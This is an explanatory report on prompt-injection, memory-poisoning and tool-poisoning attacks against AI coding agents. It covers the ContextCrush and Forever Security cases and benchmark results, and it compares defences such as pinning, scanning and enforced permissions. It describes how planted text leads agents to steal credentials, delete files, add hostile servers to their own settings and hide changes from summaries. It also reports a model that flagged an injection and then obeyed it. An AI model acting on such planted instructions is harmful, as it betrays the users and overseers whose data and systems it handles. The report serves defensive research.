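Upstash's Context7 service gives coding agents up-to-date software documentation through an MCP server. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports that it has more than 8 million downloads. Researchers at Noma found that an attacker could place instructions in its Custom AI Instructions feature, and that the server passed them to agents unfiltered. They named the flaw ContextCrush.

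The attack begins when a developer asks for coding help and the agent looks up a library's documentation. The result includes the attacker's instructions. The agent then reads credentials from the developer's files and sends them to a place the attacker controls, which Help Net Security reports is a GitHub issue. VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* adds that the agent can delete the developer's files.

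Context7 supplies only the untrusted content. The agent's other tools read the files and send the data, so a reviewer who looked at Context7 alone would see a server that returns documentation. This makes the flaw's severity hard to rate. Infosecurity Magazine called it critical, while VulnCheck rates it medium, at 6.4 out of 10, for version 2.1.2 and earlier. Within that score, VulnCheck rates the harm to Context7 itself as none and the harm to connected systems as high. If the agent had no way to send data out, the theft would fail, but the agent could still delete the files, because deletion requires only the attacker's text and write permission.

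## What do written guardrails and persistent memory change?

A guardrail is a rule meant to keep an agent from doing harm. For example, a developer worried about deletions like those in ContextCrush might add "Ask before deleting any file" to the agent's instructions. A written guardrail like this makes a harmful action less likely but cannot rule it out. Persistent memory, anything an agent keeps from one session to the next, lets a single lapse affect the agent's behaviour for weeks.

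### Written and enforced rules

A written instruction about deleting files is text in the context window like any other, so it works only if the model interprets it as covering the case at hand and then follows it. The client can enforce a similar rule in code by stopping before each delete command and asking the user, regardless of what the model has read. Enforced controls have their own weaknesses, but an attacker cannot defeat them just by getting the model to treat a deletion as acceptable.

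A written rule reaches the model in the same input as the attacker's text. If a skill tells the model to ask before deleting and a web page claims that the user has already approved the deletion, the model has to decide whether to ask anyway or accept the claim.

The wording of a safety rule can cause problems even without an attacker. *No Attack Required* (2026) points out that skills state their safety rules in prose, so two agents, or two runs of the same agent, may interpret a rule differently. One model might treat overwriting a file as deleting it, and another might not. *AgentGuard* (2026) derives rules from coding sessions that went wrong and packages them as a separate skill. That skill adds instructions to the context but does not change tool permissions or intercept actions, so the rules aren't binding.

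In *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, Yan (2026) measured how many written security rules Claude Code could enforce with its built-in controls. Yan used a language model to find the security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files and compare each with those controls, and two security practitioners checked a sample. Only about 4–16% of the 870 rules had a matching control, depending on how close a match Yan required. For example, Claude Code can block the command in "Do not run rails credentials", but it has no matching control for "Never commit secrets or tokens" because its controls match commands and file paths and cannot recognise a secret inside a file. A team could enforce some of the remaining rules by adding its own code, such as a secret scanner.

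The two rules look the same in the file. Yan's main concern is that a developer can write the second one and move on without seeing any sign that it won't be enforced.

### What safety instructions achieve

Adding safety instructions to an agent's context usually helps, but how much depends heavily on the model. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), a safety instruction in the system prompt raised the share of safe responses at the start of a conversation from 23.6% to 60.6% for Llama-3.3-70B, but only from 5.7% to 14.8% for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. With the same instruction and a history of ordinary agent tasks, Llama-3.1-8B reached 87.4%, so the task history had a much larger effect on that model than the instruction did.

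*SafePro* (2026) found a smaller effect on professional tasks. A safety prompt cut the rate of unsafe behaviour by 5–10% for three models on 100 tasks, but the rate remained high. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), adding an explicit warning to the prompt lowered attack success for most models. Claude models gained little because attacks on them seldom succeeded even without the warning.

Specific instructions may work better. Yan cites a review in which removing one sentence about the scope of a task raised the rate of out-of-scope actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. If a model goes wrong because its instructions leave out the limits, adding them is easy and can work well.

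*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) directly compared a written rules file with an enforced control. Dhuri placed a 278-word rules file in small software projects and turned off the agents' permission prompts. In some tests, a gate (a program between the agent and a mock service) blocked forbidden requests. Across 90 steps behind the gate, agents tried to cross a boundary three times without the rules file and twice with it. All five attempts came from OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, and the gate blocked them all.

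Five attempts are too few to show whether the file made a difference. An error in Dhuri's script also left the gate in place at three of the four boundaries in all runs, with and without the file. In all five runs without the file, OpenCode used an access token that it found in the project. The token reached the service in none of the five runs with the file, which suggests that the file had an effect.

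The file had a clearer effect on ordinary work. Its instructions were to add idempotency keys, which stop a repeated request from taking effect twice, and to do exactly what the task specified. The tasks did not require these keys, but Codex CLI added them, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents followed the task, and their scores changed by less than 2.5 points. A longer list of guardrails therefore isn't necessarily safer, since each new rule can conflict with the task or with another rule.

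### Safety wording as a disguise

Attackers can write safety instructions too. The AI Now Institute built an attack on people who use agents to check an open-source library's code for security problems. In the version The Hacker News (2026) describes, the library's README recommends running a bundled security script before submitting changes. The user has asked for security testing, so the script looks like part of the job. The agent runs the script, which starts the attacker's program on the user's computer without a warning or a request for approval.

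Claude Code asks the user to trust a folder when it finds certain configuration files there, but a README is ordinary text and does not trigger that question. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic had released three patches against attacks through configuration files in the previous six months, and this attack avoids all of them.

A malicious skill could use the same disguise. An instruction to scan every document with the bundled checker sounds responsible, and may lead a model or a human reviewer to trust the whole package more, even though it doesn't show what the checker does. A reviewer should treat it as an instruction to run an unknown program, and examine that program like any other script.

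### Four kinds of memory

Agents carry information forward in several ways, and they differ in who can write to them and how long the contents last.

| Kind of memory | Example | Who can write to it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | Messages and tool results, or a summary of them | The user, the model and anyone whose text a tool returns | Usually until the session ends |
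| Stored notes | "The user prefers short reports" | The model, or a separate program that watches the conversation | Until someone deletes the note |
| Files loaded at every start | AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md | Anyone, or any program, with write access to the folder | Until someone edits the file |
| Saved settings | Tool servers, permissions and trusted folders | The user, the client, or an agent that can edit the settings file | Until someone changes the setting |

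History, notes and instruction files are text, so an attacker who plants instructions there still needs the model to follow them each time. But the client applies saved settings in code. If an attacker gets the model to change a setting once, the change takes effect in later sessions whether or not the model would follow the attacker's instructions again.

Agents also save a user's trust decisions as settings. *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, by the security vendor Mindgard, reports that when a user approves a folder in Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI, the approval also covers every later change to the files in it. Mindgard says it reported this to all three developers in February 2026 and that they closed the reports.

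### How one instruction becomes a lasting one

Memory poisoning is an attack that puts false or harmful content in an agent's memory so that it affects later sessions. Suppose the agent that writes the weekly sales report also saves notes to its memory. A customer writes in an order note that the company sends a copy of each report to an outside auditor, and gives an address.

1. The agent reads the order note while it works on this week's report.
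2. The agent, or the program that manages its memory, saves the claim as a fact about the company.
3. The note stays in storage after the session ends. If the entry does not record its source, nothing connects it with the customer.
4. The following Monday, the manager asks for the report, and the memory system puts the note into the new prompt because it is about reports.
5. The model adds the "auditor" to the recipients.
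6. The agent saves a record of the completed task, which now includes the extra recipient.

By the last step there are two poisoned entries, and the agent wrote the second one itself. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) calls the survival of the original entry "persistence" and the appearance of new poisoned entries "propagation".

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways outside text can get through the second step. The text may tell the agent to remember something. It may also look like the kind of information the system prompt tells the agent to save. When a conversation grows too long, the client may summarise it into memory, and an attacker can repeat a claim so that it appears important in the summary. Finally, some agents turn a completed task into a new skill, including any step that an attacker added.

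That last route is especially worrying for skills. HERMES, an agent that writes its own skills, saves each new one without any inspection. It also revises its skills after use and treats steps that ran without an error as correct, so a harmful step that causes no errors can become an established part of the skill.

### How often memory poisoning works

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested six models with 700 pairs, each consisting of a document and a false memory. The documents included news articles, legal filings and code. The attacker controlled only text inside the document and could not see the user's memory or take part in later sessions. One language model proposed wordings for the attack and another criticised the failures, until they produced a template that worked across many documents.

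When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the 500 false memories about the user's preferences or beliefs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2%. Of the other 200 false memories, which were meant to change the agent's actions, GPT-5.5 saved 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5%. Part of the difference comes from the client, since GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when Pulipaka and colleagues ran it with setups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's.

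The researchers then put false memories among ordinary ones and started new sessions without the document. When the new task was on a related topic, a separate model that selected relevant memories retrieved 94–98% of the false memories about actions. Once a false memory was in the prompt, the agent acted on it in 60–89% of these sessions. On unrelated topics, retrieval fell to 13–18%. From document to harmful action on a related task, the attack succeeded 3% to 66% of the time, depending on the model.

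The attack also worked in 24 of 25 attempts on each of the public ChatGPT and Claude websites. These attempts reused attacks that had already succeeded, so they show that the problem exists in real products but not how common it is.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tested written guardrails. They first gave the model a plain rule against forming memories from instructions in outside content, then improved the rule with an automatic method, and finally let the attacker adapt to the improved version. The table gives the share of false memories about preferences and beliefs that each model saved.

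| Model | No rule | Plain rule | Improved rule | Improved rule, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6% | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6% | 6.2% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 89.4% | 0.4% | 25.2% |

The plain rule stopped the attack completely on Gemini but hardly at all on GPT-5.5, so a developer who tested it on one model could be wrong about another. The improved rule appears to work very well until attackers adapt to it, and publishing a rule gives them ample opportunity to adapt.

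Dash and colleagues compared two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running on GPT-OSS-120B. On average, 34.25% of attacks got a harmful entry into OpenClaw's memory, and 17.40% of those entries influenced a later session. For HERMES, the figures were 66.67% and 64.70%. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

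Memory design explains much of this gap. HERMES saves information more readily and puts its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw's model has to search for what it has stored. The test simplified some attacks by giving the model the hostile text directly, labeled as outside data, so the rates could differ in real use.

Yang and colleagues placed one poisoned tool result in each of 155 series of sessions and found that all five memory systems they tested were vulnerable. Tailoring the poisoned text to the memory system raised attack success by roughly 2–31%. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that poisoned memory shifted the answers of ten agents towards the attacker's goal in 55–67% of cases. Entries that arrived through tools or other agents did more damage than entries from user input.

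### The Forever Security case

In October 2026, the security vendor Forever Security reported an attack that had reached a customer's computer. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), the firm's software stopped a coding agent as it tried to install `function-color`, a malicious package from the public npm registry. The instruction to install it came from a file in the customer's Downloads folder, AGENTS.md, which looked like ordinary engineering guidelines.

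Nobody knows how the file got there. The researchers point out that a website can save a file to Downloads without a click or permission. Operating systems ask for approval before they run a downloaded program, but a text file does not trigger that check.

The researchers then opened Codex in a folder containing the file and gave it an unrelated task. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) reports that before starting the task, Codex added a server called "project tools" to its own configuration and installed the package. This configuration applies to the whole computer, so every later Codex session, in any folder, loaded the attacker's server. The attack succeeded in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless program in place of the malware.

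The attack moved from one kind of memory, an AGENTS.md file, to another, a saved server setting. The file affected only sessions in its own folder, and only if the model followed it. Once the new server was saved, the attack no longer depended on the folder or on the model following the file.

Claude Code was harder to fool. The researchers wrote a CLAUDE.md file with instructions to change Claude Code's settings, supposedly to use a company's internal gateway. The change sent Claude Code's requests and the user's login token to a server the researchers controlled. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such changes and often refuses suspicious ones, but this change went through in about half of the tests.

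Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a folder that it trusts, so the attack depends on the user having worked in Downloads before. That seems to be common, since about half the customers of Forever, a security firm, run a coding agent there, though they may not be typical. The researchers argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that obeys its instruction file is working as designed. That is true of reading the file, but the argument is less convincing for the next step, adding a tool server, because a client could require the user's approval.

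Such files can come from software libraries as well as websites. NVIDIA describes a compromised library that writes its own AGENTS.md file when it detects Codex. The file tells the agent to add a five-minute delay to programs and to leave the change out of its summaries. OpenAI concluded that this does not significantly increase the risk, because a compromised library is already dangerous. Tenable, another security vendor, reports in *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* (2026) on worms that use the configuration files of coding assistants to survive and spread between projects.

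### Defences for memory

A client can record the source of each memory when it saves it. In the sales example, the entry about the auditor would carry the label "customer's note on an order", and the client could enforce a rule that text from customers never adds an email recipient. Dash and colleagues recommend recording sources so that the agent can give less weight to entries from untrusted sources or set them aside. The client has to keep the record because models can't reliably tell where text in their context came from.

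Summaries make it harder to label memory by source, because one line may combine the user's words with text from a web page. The cautious approach is for the client to give that line the label of its least trusted source, but after a long session this could mark most of the memory as untrusted.

Reviewing entries before saving them is another defence, and a narrow policy on what the agent may save leaves less to review. Automatic review misses some attacks. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt injection detectors, and the best, PromptArmor, caught 67.67% of the poisoned inputs and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. It caught only 42.50% of the poisoned inputs that contained no obvious command, such as a false company policy. A person may also find such a policy plausible, but would be more likely to notice the problem if the client showed the policy's source next to it. To avoid constant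 questions, a client could require approval only for entries that affect recipients, payments, passwords or permissions.

An expiry date limits how long an unnoticed poisoned entry can do harm, but it does not prevent the first use. A note that expires after 30 days could still affect four or five weekly reports. An agent that saves a new record after each task can also copy the poisoned content into an entry with a later expiry date. Copies should therefore keep the source and expiry date of the original.

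A reset removes stored memory or restores an earlier copy. Restoring a copy from before the attack keeps more of the user's legitimate notes, but someone has to know when the attack began. A reset also has to cover every place the attack left something. In the Forever case, deleting AGENTS.md would leave the attacker's server in Codex's settings, and the next conversation would load it again. Forever advises users to check those settings for servers and web addresses they did not add, and to treat any computer where `function-color` was installed as compromised. Anyone who finds a planted file should also replace their login token, because a stolen token keeps working on the attacker's computer after the user has cleaned their own.

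## How can a tool definition be used to attack an agent?

Once a hostile tool server is in a client's settings, as in the Forever case, its operator can use the tool definitions to add text to the prompt of every later session. Some attacks work as soon as the model reads the definition, while others require the model to call the tool. The table applies to clients that show users little more than tool names and tool calls.

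| Attack | What the attacker controls | What the user sees | What the model sees | Does the attacker's tool have to be called? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning in the description | The description | The tool's name | The full description | No |
| Poisoned parameters | Parameter names, defaults and descriptions | The arguments of a call, if the client shows them | The full schema | Yes, if the data leaves in an argument |
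| Tool shadowing | The definition of an unrelated tool | A call to a trusted tool | Both definitions in one list | No |
| Preference manipulation | The name and description | An answer, and perhaps which tool supplied it | Rival descriptions side by side | Yes |
| Post-approval change | The definition, after approval | Nothing new | The new definition | Depends on the new text |
| Injected result | The text that the tool returns | Often only the model's summary | The full result | Yes |

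### Tool poisoning in the description

Invariant Labs, a security vendor, demonstrated tool poisoning in April 2025. Its researchers set up an MCP server with a tool that added two numbers and had an extra parameter called `sidenote`. The tool's description instructed the model to read the client's configuration file and an SSH key (a credential for logging in to other computers), put their contents in `sidenote`, and chat about arithmetic without mentioning the files. When a user of the coding program Cursor asked for a sum, the model followed these instructions, and the user saw what looked like an ordinary addition.

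In this demonstration, the model had to call the poisoned tool because the tool's argument carried the stolen data. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao et al., 2025) is a benchmark built from attacks that don't require the model to call the poisoned tool. In one example, the attacker's tool is called `security_check`, and its description contains a rule that the model must read the user's SSH key before any file operation. When the user asks for a new file, the model first reads the key with the legitimate file tool, and `security_check` never runs. Restricting the permissions of `security_check` would therefore not prevent this attack.

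According to Wang and colleagues, an effective malicious description has a condition that triggers the action, the action itself and a plausible reason for it. They also tested descriptions containing attack texts from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that puts instructions in tool results. These texts succeeded only 0.1% of the time against Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, compared with 41.8% for texts written as tool descriptions. A bare command among dozens of definitions lacks a condition that would prompt the model to act on it.

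### Parameter names, defaults and schemas

A model reads a tool's schema to work out which arguments to supply, so an attacker can request data by naming a parameter after it. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a logging tool with parameters for the name of another tool, that tool's description and the user prompt that led to the call. A model that fills in these parameters correctly sends the user's prompt to the tool's server.

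An attacker can set harmful default values, which apply when the user leaves something out. For example, a document-sharing tool could make every file public by default. The client's validation doesn't prevent this, because it checks the arguments against a schema that the attacker wrote.

In *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, Rashidi (2026) sent eight kinds of poisoned text through a real MCP client and server. A filter that searched for suspicious strings caught two of the three attacks in descriptions but neither of the two in schemas. All eight texts reached the point where a client would pass them to a model, though the test did not measure whether a model would obey them.

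Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), who both work for the software vendor Dynatrace, tested models in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*. An attack on a call's arguments, which they call parameter binding, had the highest success rate, at 108 of 208 runs. This was one of 45 scenarios, so the rate may reflect its wording more than any general weakness in how models handle parameters.

Since July 2026, a schema can also affect the client's behavior without involving the model. Model Context Protocol lets a server mark a parameter so that the client copies its value into an HTTP header, where network equipment between the client and the server can read it. The specification advises developers not to mark parameters that hold passwords or keys. Clients that use HTTP must reject a tool definition if the marking breaks certain format rules, but those rules do not cover the wording of the tool's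 description.

### Tool shadowing

In another demonstration, Invariant Labs wrote in the description of an addition tool that the separate `send_email` tool had to send every message to one address, supposedly to avoid a technical problem. The model then sent all emails to the attacker's address, even when the user had named a different recipient.

Text in one tool's definition can change how the model uses another tool, because the model reads all the definitions together. Suppose someone connected a currency converter from an unknown server to the agent that writes the weekly sales report. A rule about `send_email` in the converter's description could make the agent add an outsider to the recipients. The manager would see a request to use her usual email tool with one unfamiliar address.

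Of the three attack types in MCPTox, rules that alter the arguments of a trusted tool were the most effective, succeeding 46.7% of the time on average. Tools that imitated a common function, such as telling the time, succeeded 36.7% of the time, and tools disguised as background checks succeeded 26.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that altered arguments are harder for a model to notice because the call itself is the one the user wanted.

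An attacker can also give a tool the same name as a trusted one. Under the Model Context Protocol, tool names should be unique within a server, but two servers can each offer a tool called `search`. The client then has to decide which definition to keep or how to tell them apart.

### Preference manipulation

An attacker may only need the model to choose their tool over competing ones. The operator of the chosen tool receives the data in each call, controls the answer, and can earn money from the traffic. If two servers offer weather forecasts, the model has to choose between them largely by their names and descriptions. A false claim to be the official or most accurate source could lead it to choose the attacker's.

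Huang and colleagues tested a logging tool whose definition stated that it had the highest priority and had to run before any tool on another server. One client, Cursor, ran it automatically before other tools. Of the other six clients, four ignored the claim and two only partly resisted it.

Newer models may be harder to mislead through a tool's wording. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested tools that web pages offer to agents, and compared two older models (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of five attacks that relied on wording, three succeeded less often against the newer models and two succeeded equally often. The largest drop was from 35% to 17%. However, two attacks that needed only the presence of a malicious tool still succeeded 94% and 100% of the time on average.

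Attackers can also improve their wording systematically. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) describes ToolHijacker, a method that treats poisoning a tool's documentation as an optimisation problem, much as website owners tune pages to rank higher in search results. Preference manipulation is difficult to police because honest developers also write descriptions that encourage models to use their tools.

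### Post-approval change

A server can offer a harmless tool definition and then replace it after the user approves it. Invariant Labs warned about this attack in 2025 and called it a rug pull. The attacker may have planned it from the start, or may have bought or broken into a server that people already trusted. Rashidi included such a change among the eight techniques and tested it with a reference client. The protocol did not require the client to ask for approval again. A commercial client can add its own approval step, but a bug in that step could still let a change through.

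The July 2026 revision of MCP limits this attack only slightly. According to Model Context Protocol, a server's tool list must not vary by connection or as a side effect of other requests on the connection. A server that follows this rule cannot wait for a particular call and then add a hostile tool for that user. It also cannot give a clean list to a security scanner and a poisoned one to a user with the same credentials at the same time.

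The rule still allows the list to change over time and to depend on the requester's permissions. A server could therefore follow the rule and still show a poisoned list only to certain accounts. A hostile operator can also break the rule. The rule probably helps auditors most, because if two clients present the same credentials at the same moment and receive different lists, the server violates the standard.

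How quickly a change takes effect depends on the client. In the specification's example, a client may reuse a tool list for five minutes, so new text could arrive mid-task. The 12 setups that Shaikh and Montaruli tested fetched the list at most once per session, so a change would usually reach the model in the next session.

Shaikh and Montaruli reported to the maintainers of the MCP developer kit that a tool definition can change after approval, but the maintainers rejected the report. They replied that clients protect against this by reviewing tool calls, and that the attacker controls any notice of a change. They are right about the notice, because a hostile server need not send one. But reviewing calls is weaker protection than the reply implies, because with tool shadowing the reviewer sees a routine call to a trusted tool and has to spot one altered argument.

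### Injected text in tool results

An attacker who controls a server can keep the definition harmless and put instructions in the tool's results instead. An outsider can also put instructions there if the tool retrieves their text, as with ContextCrush. In either case, inspecting the definition would reveal nothing wrong. The model has to call the tool first, but Wang and colleagues suggest that a result is then more prominent than a description because it is the newest text in the context window. This may explain why the InjecAgent texts worked as results but failed as descriptions.

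Error messages are a convenient place for an attacker to put instructions. The Model Context Protocol recommends that clients pass a tool's errors to the model so that the model can correct its request and retry. A hostile server could report that a call failed because it didn't include the contents of some private file. The model would then have a reason to fetch the file, since following an error message is normally the right thing to do.

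The specification requires servers to sanitise their output. This helps when an honest server passes on malicious text from outside, but not when the server's operator is the attacker. A server can also publish a schema for its results, and clients should check results against it. But an instruction inside a text field is still valid text, so it passes the check.

### What the tests found

MCPTox uses 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. Wang and colleagues report 1,348 attack cases, although their counts by attack type add up to 1,497. For each case, they added a poisoned definition to the server's real ones, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded the calls it wrote. They counted an attack as successful if the model called a legitimate tool to do what the attacker wanted. The average success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%.

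Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models between 22 and 24 July 2026. They used 11 agent frameworks (software libraries for building agents) and OpenAI's interface without a framework. They ran the tools and set up a server to record any data the agent sent out. The overall attack success rate was 22.9%.

| Developer | MCPTox, 2025 | Shaikh and Montaruli, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
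| OpenAI | o1-mini 72.8%, GPT-4o-mini 61.8%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 14.9% | GPT-OSS-120B 38.1%, GPT-5.5 12.4% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 34.3% | Sonnet 4.5 14.5%, Haiku 4.5 12.5%, Sonnet 5 1.9%, Opus 4.8 1.5%, Fable 5 0.4% |
| DeepSeek | R1 70.9%, V3 56.5% | V3.2 44.0%, R1 3.6% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash 59.7%, Gemma 2 9B 14.5% | Gemma 3 27B 4.1% |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 70B 24.6%, Llama 3.1 8B 14.1% | Llama 4 Maverick 44.1%, Llama 4 Scout 28.1% |
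| Mistral | Mistral 8.3% | Mistral Large 3 43.7%, Ministral 3 14B 34.3%, Mistral Large 2 21.6% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-32B 58.5% with reasoning, 23.7% without | Qwen3-Next-80B 29.8% |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 70.2% | Not tested |
| Amazon | Not tested | Nova Pro 49.7% |
| Zhipu | Not tested | GLM-5 24.3% |

The two columns are not directly comparable. DeepSeek-R1 has an attack success rate of 70.9% in one and 3.6% in the other. The versions may differ, but a gap that large suggests that the choice of attacks and the method of counting successes matter as much as the model. A low figure in 2026 therefore does not by itself show that models have improved since MCPTox.

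Comparisons within the July 2026 test are more informative. The three newest Claude models were all below 2%, while the two older ones were at 12.5% and 14.5%. Mistral Large 3, however, was twice as vulnerable as Mistral Large 2. MCPTox had suggested that more capable models are often easier to attack because they follow instructions better, but that clearly no longer holds for every developer.

In MCPTox, every model explicitly refused in less than 3% of cases, and most failed attacks failed because the model ignored the poisoned text. In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of 530 runs (42%). However, in 4 of the 10 successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model described the text as a prompt injection and then carried out the instruction anyway.

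The 22.9% also includes attacks that did not deliver the planted secret, which reached the recording server in only 255 of the 2,113 successful attacks. In most of the others, the model made the harmful call but the test was not set up to deliver anything, for example because the attacker's tool was a dummy. The low rates for newer models may also be too optimistic, because all the attacks used published techniques that could have been in the models' training data, and nobody adapted them to each model. The old rates are out of date for the newest Claude models, but tool poisoning still succeeded more than 40% of the time against four of the 18 models.

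### How much the client matters

Huang and colleagues tested four attacks on seven clients in November 2025 and published the results in March 2026. A result is "safe" if the client or its model prevented the attack, "partial" if the attack ran with warnings or limits, and "unsafe" if it succeeded undetected.

| Client | Reading private files | Logging tool use | Disguised phishing link | Running a remote script |
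|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

Of the 28 combinations, 16 were safe, 7 partial and 5 unsafe. Five of the seven clients did not check tool definitions at all, and the other two checked them only partly. Cursor and Cline ran the remote script only when someone explicitly told them to, so those results are less alarming than they look.

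Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Their test can't really establish this, because the clients did not all use the same model. Cursor chose among several models by default, Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Langflow used Claude Opus 4. Huang and colleagues also attribute many of the safe results to refusals by the model.

Shaikh and Montaruli ran nearly every model through every framework, which better separates the effect of the model from that of the framework. Nine of their 12 setups had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, while differences between models were far larger. This is good evidence that the model matters more when the surrounding software has no defences. It doesn't show that a client with good defences would make little difference, because none of the setups deliberately checked tool descriptions.

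The exceptions were mostly accidental. AG2's rate was only 4.6% because its software rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed. The rate for smolagents was 34.4%, which the researchers attribute to its presenting tools to the model as code.

### Showing the user the full definition

Tool poisoning depends partly on the user and the model seeing different text, so the obvious remedy is to show the user the full text. This would have exposed the Invariant Labs attacks to anyone who read the description. Rashidi argues that the approval screen must match the model's input exactly, because software can fail to display some characters that it still passes to the model. One of the eight techniques hid text this way. A similar trick failed in all 209 runs in the July 2026 model test, so the technique may be less dangerous in practice than it sounds.

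A complete display is only useful if people read it. Huang and colleagues found that Claude Desktop and Cline showed all of a call's arguments but made users scroll sideways to see long ones, so an attacker can put stolen data at the far end of the line. Users who approve dozens of calls a day are also unlikely to study each one, and a malicious definition may look harmless even to a careful reader.

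### Hashing and pinning

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a text, and changing even one character gives a different hash. The most direct defence against changes after approval is to pin the tool, which means the client stores the hash of the definition the user approved and refuses any other version until the user approves it. Shaikh and Montaruli point out that this requires little computation, yet none of the frameworks they tested compared definitions between fetches. The client has to keep the hash after the session ends, or it will treat a definition that changed between sessions as one the user has never approved before.

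The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol makes pinning slightly easier by recommending that servers return tools in a consistent order. This is meant to help caching, but it should also keep a hash of the whole list from changing just because the order did. Clients would still do better to pin each tool separately, since a user who gains new permissions may legitimately see new tools.

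Pinning does not show whether the original definition was safe. It also does not detect changes to the server's code or hostile content in a tool's results. Honest developers revise their descriptions too, so users who are often asked to approve small edits may stop reading them.

### Prefixing names by server

A client can avoid name collisions by adding a server label to each tool's name, so that `search` becomes, for example, `files.search` or `web.search`. The Model Context Protocol recommends this or a similar method. It warns clients not to rely on the name a server gives itself, because two servers can claim the same one, so the client should assign the label.

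Pydantic AI, one of the frameworks in the July 2026 test, goes further and rejects duplicate names. This blocked the 14 scenarios that reused a trusted tool's name and helped reduce the overall attack success rate against it to 16.6%. Neither prefixing names nor rejecting duplicates stops shadowing through a description, because the attacker's text can mention the prefixed name or refer to "any email tool".

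### Scanning and rewriting descriptions

Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that looked for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and unusually long descriptions. It rejected 20 of the 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine only recommended another tool from the same server, which is helpful in a harmless definition but is also how shadowing works. The scanner missed attacks outside the description and some phrased as company policy.

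Another approach is to replace the server's description with a new one. *Weighing the Envelope* describes TRUSTDESC, which generates descriptions from the tool's code. This would remove false claims and instructions unrelated to what the tool does. But it needs access to the code, which users of a remote server normally don't have.

Developers also disagree about who should check tool definitions. LangChain told Shaikh and Montaruli that its library is meant to pass on definitions unchanged. Microsoft replied that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. Both positions are defensible for a library, but they leave the checking to application developers, who may assume the library has already done it.

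### The layered defence

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues combined three defences in *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs* (December 2025). Digital signatures detect changes to a tool's definition, a second language model checks the definition for suspicious meaning, and fixed rules block risky patterns while the agent runs. They tested DeepSeek-V3, LLaMA-3.5 and, in a later version of the paper, GPT-5.3, using tools and descriptions they had written themselves.

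Many of the poisoned descriptions contained no obvious command. For example, one included the claim that a document search would prioritise "employee-related context" to improve accuracy. The table gives the share of tool calls that were unsafe, the share of harmless calls that the defence blocked, and the average response time.

| Defence | Unsafe calls | Harmless calls blocked | Response time |
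|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 7% | 4.8 seconds |
| Signatures only | 29% | 9% | 5.1 seconds |
| Fixed rules only | 27% | 14% | 5.5 seconds |
| Second model only | 22% | 19% | 5.9 seconds |
| All three | 15% | 22% | 6.5 seconds |

The combined defence prevented more than half of the unsafe calls but tripled the number of harmless calls blocked. Jamshidi and colleagues report that task success fell from 93.5% to 78.4%. This drop reflects the same wrongly blocked calls, because the success rate and the rate of wrongly blocked calls add up to exactly 100% in each configuration in that comparison. More than one in five legitimate requests failed, which many users would not tolerate.

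With all three defences on, 18% of calls were unsafe under tool poisoning, 11% under shadowing and 15% under post-approval change. The 15% is surprising, since a client that refused every changed definition would block that attack completely. Signatures may be part of the reason, because they can prove who published a definition, but a publisher who turns hostile can sign the new version too.

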